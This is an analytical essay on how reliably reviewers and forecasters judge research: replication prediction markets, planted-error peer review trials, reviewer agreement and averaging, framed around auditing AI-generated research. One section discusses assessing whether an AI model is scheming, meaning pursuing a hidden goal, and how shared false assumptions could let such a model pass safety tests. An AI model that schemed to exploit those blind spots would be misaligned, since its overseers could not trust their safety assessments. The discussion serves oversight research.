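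### Scientists' forecasts of replications

Researchers can measure scientists' judgement directly by asking them to predict whether a published finding will replicate, and then running the replication. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and their colleagues did this with prediction markets in psychology and economics. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays out if the finding replicates, so its price can be read as an estimate of the probability of replication. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects.

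SCORE collected human predictions of whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. One team used surveys and prediction markets, while the other had people discuss each claim in small groups and combined their estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications.

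Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people with no professional background in social science to predict, from short descriptions, whether 27 studies would replicate. Some participants also learned how strong the original statistical evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a prediction market whose opening prices were calculated from each study's *p*-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect.

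| Forecast | Replications | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market of psychologists (Dreber) | 41 | 71% |
| Markets, four projects pooled | 103 | 73% |
| SCORE, market | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE, discussion groups | 37 | 68% |
| Laypeople, description only | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| COVID-19 preprints, *p*-value formula | 29 | 76% |
| COVID-19 preprints, final market price | 29 | 69% |

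About half of the findings in these projects replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 individual claims (55%) replicated in SCORE. Someone who always predicts success would therefore be right about half the time, and scientists' forecasts contain real information. The small differences in the table mean little, because 73% and 68% of 37 replications differ by only two findings.

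Much of the skill seems to be reading the published statistics. In the COVID-19 project, trading did not improve on the formula that set the opening prices, and groups of experienced participants were not detectably more accurate than groups of beginners. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models that got 70% right, about as accurate as the markets. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could predict the results for 22 new hypotheses, when they had no original *p*-value to use. That study had only 39 participants, so it may have missed a modest ability.

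This suggests that specialist auditors add little when judging whether a statistical result looks fragile. A careful outsider or a simple formula can do that, leaving specialists to work on what the published numbers don't show. None of these judgements replaces collecting new data. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, concluded that their market had some predictive power but that running the replications was much more informative.

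Computer forecasts give a small test of whether feedback matters. SCORE's automated systems learned from human assessments and a limited set of outcomes. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that they came to resemble the human judgements a little but could not tell replicable claims from others. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition on the same task. It scored teams by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25.

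The organisers then released the first round's outcomes for training. In the second round, the best model from each of fifteen teams beat 0.25, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median accuracy of 63%, up from 51%. The third round drew its claims from health research, and only eight of fifteen teams beat the baseline, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. New teams had joined and the last round had only 41 claims, so feedback isn't the only possible explanation for these changes. But Kahneman and Klein would predict both the improvement after training on known outcomes and the decline in a new environment.

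### Rank, citations and track record

Editors tend to choose reviewers by reputation. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether reputation predicts good judgement. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 incentives. Then they showed 208 academics the results for three of the incentives and asked them to forecast the results for the other 15.

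The average of all the academics' forecasts correlated well with the results (0.77) and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Full professors did no better than assistant professors, and highly cited academics did no better than others. Being a psychologist or an economist made no difference, nor did having worked on the particular incentive. The academics had wrongly expected the most cited among them to do better and PhD students to do worse.

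Performance on a sample item was more useful. One of the fifteen forecasts required little more than interpolating between two known results, and people who got it nearly right also did better on the rest. DellaVigna and Pope used this item, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the online workers. The average forecast of 20 of these workers was typically closer to the truth than that of 20 academics, with a typical error of 81 points against 101. But the same method hardly helped to pick the best academics.

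*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a later and larger study, had mostly similar results. It analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people did consistently well across studies.

The main counterexample is the Forecasting Collaborative, in which teams of social scientists predicted how measures such as life satisfaction and political polarisation would change over a year. On average they did no better than simple statistical models. But according to the organisers, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, teams that had published on the topic tended to be more accurate, while more confident teams did not. Perhaps knowing a topic helps when there is plenty of data about it. There is little about how fast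 strangers press keys, which DellaVigna and Pope asked experts to predict. The two researchers themselves expected experts to have more of an edge on subjects with more economic or institutional detail.

Forecasting a result is a different skill from finding an error in a proof. Outsiders did badly on GPQA's specialist questions and in Collins's marking exercise, so an auditor needs to know the field. The forecasting studies suggest that seniority is a poor way to choose among people who know the field, and that it would be better to give candidates papers with planted errors and count how many they find.

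Such a test would need around 19 planted errors to distinguish a reviewer who finds half of all serious errors from one who finds 29%, with a gap of about two standard errors. With one error in each paper and 20 hours to read each paper, the test would take 380 hours, which is all the time a specialist in the invented subfield could give over four years. To reduce this time, the organisers would have to put several errors in each paper or use short extracts, and either change would make the test less like a real audit.

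### Is checking easier than producing?

Even a poor reviewer might be good enough if checking research is much easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that checking is usually much easier, including in alignment research. If he is right, people could let AI systems do the research and stay in control by checking the results.

Kahneman and Klein describe two cases that support Leike. One is a word puzzle in which people try to work out what *dive*, *light* and *rocket* have in common. Few find the answer quickly, but everyone who hears "sky" can see that it is right. The other is from chess, where Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find but could recognise when someone led them through the moves.

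But the people checking Fischer were grandmasters, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this matters a great deal because people who haven't mastered a field often can't recognise good work in it. A novice shown Fischer's move would have to take someone's word that it was good. Hiring an expert doesn't help either, because a person who can't tell good work from bad will have trouble telling good experts from bad ones.

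Wentworth also gives an example where expertise and careful repetition might both fail. He found two very different figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating either experiment would give the same number. He attributes the difference to a false assumption about what one of the experiments measures, which the researchers never stated and may not have noticed. A reviewer has to think of the assumption before anyone can test it.

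The two conditions settle part of this dispute. Leike's claim is strongest where correct answers have recognisable features and the person checking has learned to spot them, as with the word puzzle, grandmaster chess or a short proof that uses standard tools. Wentworth's novices have not had that practice, so their failures don't show that specialists would fail. His point about unstated assumptions does apply to specialists, because a reviewer never gets feedback about an assumption that everyone overlooks.

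Even when checking is easy, people may not do it. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people first think of 10 cents. Adding up the prices takes a few seconds and shows that this is wrong, because the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. About half the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. Unlike these students, auditors know that their job is to check, but they still have to decide which of a paper's many plausible steps to check.

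In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a middle position that ranks kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. The easiest is what he calls "number-go-up" research, which tries to improve a clear score, such as how efficiently a model trains. Normal science comes next, because experiments or proofs can test its claims, though people still have to interpret the results. Conceptual research is the hardest, because neither proofs nor experiments help much and readers have to rely on their sense of what is plausible. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research by this definition because physicists could test its predictions.

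Carlsmith replies similarly to the neurotransmitter example. It may take conceptual insight to suspect that an experiment measured the wrong thing, but once someone raises the possibility, another experiment can probably test it. He therefore expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology, where the record is decent. Wentworth answers that this works only for possibilities someone raises. A researcher can usually check whether an AI system is right about a missing idea it points out in a paper, but has no specific suggestion to check if the system replies that nothing is missing.

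Carlsmith's ordering closely follows the amount of feedback each kind of research provides, so the evidence on expertise mostly supports it. For the middle of the scale, the replication forecasts give a rough estimate that scientists are right about seven times in ten when half the findings are false. Tetlock's results give reason to doubt expert judgement at the bottom, because much conceptual alignment research concerns how future AI systems will behave. Wentworth's objection still stands, because a project high on the scale can depend on a judgement that belongs near the bottom. Someone has to decide that an experiment measures the right thing, and its results may not show whether that decision was correct.

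### Judging whether an AI system is safe

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving's paper on automated alignment is about a judgement of this kind. Companies hope to use each generation of AI agents to study whether the next is safe. This work would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system tried to deceive anyone.

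An assessment depends on two fuzzy tasks, and the first is deciding what the tests show. It isn't safe to give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws, and judge how far the results carry over. Even work that seems well defined requires such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

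The other task is to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that a model isn't scheming. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper, taken alone, halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that all ten share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass the tests as easily as a safe one, the probability is about 17%. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would barely change that figure, and an auditor who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

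Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that bad judgement is also common in ordinary science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Science progressed because later work corrected the mistake, but an error in a safety assessment might be corrected only after a company had deployed a dangerous model.

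One response is to break the judgement into smaller parts that people can check more reliably. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until their disagreement narrows to a single step, which a person then judges. Bowkis and colleagues think this would help if each step were easier to judge than the whole, but some steps would still be fuzzy, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share assumptions.

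Another reply is to create the missing feedback. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. They also suggest practising on finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen. Exercises like these would give reviewers prompt and clear feedback, which is Kahneman and Klein's second condition. They would help less with the first condition, a regular environment, because a cue that reveals scheming in today's models may not reveal it in a more capable one.

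## How many errors a careful reviewer finds

Medical journals have long tested how many errors their reviewers find by sending them papers with deliberate errors. The organisers add flaws from a list to a real or invented paper, send it to reviewers who don't know about the list, and count how many of the flaws each review mentions. Because the organisers know which flaws they added, they can calculate a detection rate, which they couldn't do from ordinary referee reports. They would also have to send out clean copies to calculate a false alarm rate, and the main medical trials didn't do this.

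### The BMJ trial

The detection rate of 0.29 in the invented subfield comes from a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each paper. About 600 reviewers took part, roughly half of those eligible. They had three weeks for each paper, received the journal's usual guidance and worked without pay. They knew the papers were part of a study, but not that errors had been added. Two researchers counted the inserted errors reported in each review without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely (intraclass correlation coefficient 0.91).

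In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one major error or none.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance should decide which patients get the new treatment. If doctors can influence the choice, the groups may differ from the start, and the comparison means little. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed this error out, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the study's context, possibly because anyone trained to read clinical trials looks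 for biased randomisation, while judging context requires knowledge from outside the paper.

The trial was designed mainly to test training. After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on appraising trials, another received a self-taught package based on the same materials, and a third received nothing. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months after it.

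| Average major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find nearly one more error in the second paper. By the third paper, this advantage had shrunk by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers found more errors than before, not because the trained reviewers got worse. The untrained reviewers may have benefited from practising on two papers, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find. Even the best group missed over 60% of the major errors. About four in five trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

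Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, against 76% of the untrained group.

### A rate per error

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, a detection rate of about 0.29. The averages for the later papers are higher, but they include trained reviewers, and some of the weaker reviewers had dropped out by then. Reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

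This rate is per error, and the chance of finding at least one error in a flawed paper can be much higher. If a reviewer finds each error independently with probability 0.29, the chance of finding at least one of *k* errors is 1 − 0.71^*k*, which is 29% for one error, 64% for three and 95% for nine. In the invented subfield each flawed paper has exactly one serious error, so the two rates are the same. If each flawed paper had three, a single careful read would flag about 13 of the 20 flawed papers instead of 6. But the reviewer would still miss 71% of the errors, so an author who corrected everything in the review would usually return a paper that still had errors.

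Reviewers who notice an error don't always recommend rejecting the paper, either. About a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second or third paper, although each paper had nine major errors.

The average also conceals large differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.4. We can estimate how much the reviewers themselves differed from the formula

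variance of the count = *n*μ(1 − μ) + *n*(*n* − 1)σ²

where *n* is the number of errors, μ is the average detection rate and σ is the standard deviation of individual reviewers' detection rates. With *n* = 9, μ = 0.287 and a variance of 1.9² = 3.61, σ comes to about 0.16. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would therefore find about 44% of the errors, and one the same distance below would find about 13%. Some of this difference may be effort rather than skill, and the formula assumes that finding one error doesn't help a reviewer find another. Still, it suggests that choosing reviewers by testing them could raise the detection rate by more than a day's training did.

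### Earlier trials and the effect of a positive result

Six years before its training trial, the BMJ tested whether reviewers work better when they don't know the authors' names or have to sign their reports. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and her colleagues describe adding eight weaknesses to an accepted paper and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they received mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Neither blinding nor signing affected how many the reviewers found.

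In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent a paper on an invented drug trial, with ten major errors in it, to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of them, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. The second finding may be the most worrying for audits, because half of an auditor's job is deciding whether a paper supports its claims.

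| Trial | Major errors in the paper | Average found | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Godlee, 1998 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Baxt, 1998 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Schroter, first paper, before training | 9 | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| Schroter, second paper, untrained group | 9 | 2.13 | 0.24 |
| Schroter, third paper, untrained group | 9 | 2.71 | 0.30 |

These rates are surprisingly close, given that different people designed the errors for different papers. All three trials were in medicine, though, and two were at the same journal.

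The result of a study can also affect how many errors reviewers find in it. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive. According to a summary by EASE, an association of science editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals found fewer errors in the positive version and were more likely to recommend it for publication. They also gave its methods higher marks, although the methods sections were identical.

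The most likely explanation is that people ask what went wrong only when a result is disappointing. Much of the AI-generated research that auditors see will report a success, such as a proof of an open problem or a training method that beats the previous best. For these papers, the average detection rate from medical trials may overestimate how many errors auditors find. An easy precaution would be to have auditors judge the methods before they see the results.

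### What referees do in mathematics

Mathematics ought to be easier to review, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Studies of refereeing in mathematics mostly examine how referees work and whether they agree, so they don't give a detection rate to compare with the medical ones. They do show why such a rate would be hard to define.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing a reason other mathematicians had given for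 rejecting it.

If they had overlooked a mistake, many would presumably have changed their verdict once someone pointed it out. So this looks more like a disagreement about how much a proof may leave out than a failure to detect errors. Weber and Czocher (2019) report compatible results in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, for which they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a proof that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, and knew that colleagues might see these differently. An auditor's verdict on an AI-generated proof should therefore be fairly reliable when the proof uses standard methods and spells them out, but verdicts will vary more between auditors when the proof skips steps or argues in an unfamiliar way.

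Published proofs nearly always skip steps, because a proof with every detail would be too long to read. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers about how referees cope with this. Referees usually check closely the places where they know that kind of argument is likely to fail, and anything that looks suspicious, rather than reading line by line. They also consider the author's reputation, but only in areas where the author has a track record. Many papers have only one referee. In an earlier survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof.

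Referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they come to a step they can't follow and ask the author about it. The author can usually fill the gap, but occasionally has to withdraw the paper. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, two referees spent a summer on it and sent him questions every day. One question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help.

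With this way of working, a false alarm takes little time to resolve, because a good author can answer an unnecessary question in a paragraph. But it is riskier with AI-generated proofs, because their errors may not be where human mathematicians usually make them.

In a companion article, Greiffenhagen (2023) describes how editors at prestigious mathematics journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on whether a paper is important, and look for someone to check the proof only if the answer is yes. One referee said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". The editors he interviewed accept that mistakes get published, and trust that other mathematicians will eventually find the ones in important papers. Less important papers may have no later readers to find their mistakes.

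### Whether reviewers were really trying

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper for the BMJ without knowing that the journal had planted eight errors in it. In the first of two letters by Greenhalgh and Wells in *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. By the trial's scoring, she could have found at most three of the eight errors, although she had reached the right verdict and saw no point in spending more time on the paper.

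Schroter and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is a strong one against treating the counts as a measure of ability. But if stopping early explained most of the low counts, the reviewers who rejected a paper should have listed fewer errors than the others, and they listed more. In Baxt's trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the few who recommended acceptance found 17%. Those who recommended acceptance had no fatal flaw to stop at, yet they found the smallest share. So stopping early probably lowered the counts of the better reviewers, but it can't explain why others let the paper through.

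A reviewer can't stop early in this way when a paper has only one serious error, so 0.29 may be too low for the invented subfield. There are also reasons to think it is too high. The BMJ reviewers were volunteers who knew that researchers would study their reviews. Some noticed that the papers came from published articles, realised that someone had corrupted them, and looked harder. Nine major errors also make a paper look bad as a whole, a warning that reviewers don't get from a single error in an otherwise excellent paper.

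The same people might have done considerably better with twenty paid hours for each paper, but we can't tell from this evidence, including the medical trials.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The people who plant the errors also decide how hard they are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. On the final version, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

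A detection rate therefore depends on the errors as much as on the reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, with at most four in any one copy, because real papers rarely have a major flaw on every page. They also had each AI reviewer read a copy of every paper without the inserted errors, to measure the false alarm rate. Detection generally rose with severity. A trial of human reviewers with the same design would fill the largest gap in the medical evidence, because it would measure detection and false alarm rates together, on papers that look normal.

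Some studies measure how well reviewers find errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of real randomised trials. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites another in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. These detection rates are lower than those for planted major errors, so there is little sign that planted errors make reviewers look worse than they are. The comparison is loose, because many reporting deficiencies are minor and a reviewer may notice one without mentioning it.

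### Whether medical reviewers can stand in for specialists

The BMJ papers were about medical records and communication with patients, topics that Schroter and colleagues chose because they apply to all areas of health care. The reviewers therefore weren't far outside their expertise, but they weren't the leading specialists either. Specialists would probably have caught more of the errors about context, which the BMJ reviewers were weak at finding.

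On the other hand, the trials in those papers were straightforward, and a textbook would have been enough to identify many of the errors. Frontier research uses newer methods, and fewer people have seen them fail. I don't think these two differences can be netted out from the existing evidence, so the sensible course is to try a range of detection rates in the invented subfield. As before, 20 of the 100 papers have a serious error and the false alarm rate is 0.10:

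| Detection rate | Flawed papers that pass | Chance of a serious error after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 16 | 18.2% |
| 0.29 | 14.2 | 16.5% |
| 0.40 | 12 | 14.3% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 10.0% |

Even if frontier specialists are twice as good as the BMJ's reviewers, one in ten of the papers they pass has a serious error.

### Errors in papers that passed review

Recent evidence from machine learning makes the assumption that a fifth of papers have a serious error plausible. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a program that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and results that contradict the text. They ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

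The researchers themselves then checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. To estimate how many mistakes the program missed, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60%. Correcting for both figures gives about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.4 real mistakes per published paper. This estimate is rough because the planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

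Most of the mistakes were minor, but the program flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or seriously mislead a reader, in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Some of these mistakes would not overturn a paper's main claim, so the share of papers with a serious error, as defined for the invented subfield, is probably lower. Reviewers had already rejected the papers they thought were worst, so those are not included in these figures.

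## How far reviewers agree, and what extra reviewers add

If one careful reviewer misses about seven in ten serious errors, the obvious remedy is to use several reviewers, as most journals and conferences already do. How much this helps depends on how similar their judgements are. Reviewers who judge similarly give a steadier average score, but they also tend to miss the same errors, so a second or third reviewer finds little that the first did not.

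### Agreement between single reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation (or squared correlation, when a study didn't report one) was 0.34, and the mean kappa was 0.17. So about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts, and the rest came from reviewers and chance.

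Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. The researchers' model predicts agreement of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. They suspect that journals publish small studies of agreement mostly when the agreement is high. When larger studies were given more weight, the mean was 0.23. The researchers found no detectable difference in agreement between fields, but only seven of the 44 coefficients they compared came from the natural sciences, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

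Grant reviewers sometimes don't agree at all. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's procedure. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of the team as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. An audit that asks for errors instead of scores would avoid this scoring problem.

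Competent reviewers can produce a result like this if the works they score are nearly alike in quality. The ICC then falls towards zero, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee explain in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. NIH had eventually funded every application in the study that found this result, so those applications probably differed little. Erosheva and colleagues estimated a single-reviewer reliability of 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method, for 72 biomedical applications to another programme. When they kept only the best of those applications, the estimates were low and sometimes zero. The same could happen with a batch of papers from one AI model if all of them are about equally polished.

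*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports very high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for an EU fellowship programme.

### Two committees for the same papers

Several reviewers and a chair decide whether a conference accepts a paper, and they might correct one another's mistakes. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS tested this by sending a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

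The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. As in 2014, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kappa works out at 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, roughly twice the mean for single journal reviewers.

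Rejections were more stable, since only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected in 2021 were accepted by the other. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in grants, where pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top ones. Much of this pattern can arise by chance, because two committees that each reject more than three-quarters of papers will often reject the same ones. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that people recognise bad work more easily than good work.

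Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, writes that the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind. From public scores, Huang estimates that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that in a randomised experiment at the ICML 2026 conference, rules on reviewers' use of language models made almost no difference to scores or decisions.

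Agreement did fall in scores given before any discussion. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. At least up to 2025, reviews of the same paper were no more scattered than before, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause. Instead, fewer papers stood out from the rest, which made ordinary differences of opinion matter more.

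### What averaging does

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average score. If a single review has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* independent reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34, three reviewers reach 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61 and eight reach 0.80. The lower estimates of *r* give less:

| Reviewers | *r* = 0.34 (journals) | *r* = 0.23 (journals, large studies weighted more) | *r* = 0.19 (ICLR 2027) |
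| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

When reviewers agree very little, a reliable evaluation requires an impractical number of them. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that three reviewers reach a reliability of only 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5.

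The NeurIPS experiments provide a check on the journal figure, because the correlation between two committees' average scores should equal the reliability of either average. If a single review has a reliability of *r* = 0.34, averages of three reviews should correlate at 0.61 and averages of four at 0.67. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014, when papers had at least three reviewers, and 0.575 before discussion in 2021, when papers usually had four by Huang's count. These correlations imply a single-review reliability of at most 0.29 for 2014 and about 0.25 for 2021, so the lower journal estimate may be the better guide.

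A reliable score can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting the references. Forscher's reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the AI reviewers would look far more reliable than people, but at ICLR 2026 the scores in AI-written reviews predicted final decisions less well than human scores did.

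### Disagreement about merit and about correctness

Most of these figures combine disagreement about whether a paper is good with disagreement about whether it is correct. Disagreement about merit doesn't matter in an audit, because auditors aren't judging whether a result is exciting. When reviewers disagree about correctness, someone has to find out who is mistaken, but that is still better than both of them passing a flawed paper, because the organisers know where to look.

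Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS seems to have been about merit. Senior committee members commented on 99 of the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But some decisions differed because one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

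The conference accepted a split paper unless the committee that rejected it had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. It rejected four papers on this ground, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Roughly 3% of the splits (six of 203) therefore involved a fatal or possibly fatal flaw. Fatal errors may have been much more common, because this count leaves out every error that both committees missed. The four rejected papers are alarming for an audit because a whole committee had recommended accepting each of them.

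Sometimes it is hard to tell which kind of disagreement has occurred. In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted published papers under invented names and affiliations to the journals that had printed them. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went to review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Either the original reviewers had missed real flaws or the new ones were raising false alarms. The invented affiliations were also obscure, which may have made reviewers more inclined to find fault.

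An audit therefore shouldn't average verdicts or take a vote, because a real error found by one reviewer is still an error even if two others passed the paper.

### The chance that someone finds the error

The formula for one reviewer and several errors also covers one error and several independent reviewers. If each finds it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* reviewers does is

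1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.29, three reviewers have a chance of 0.64.

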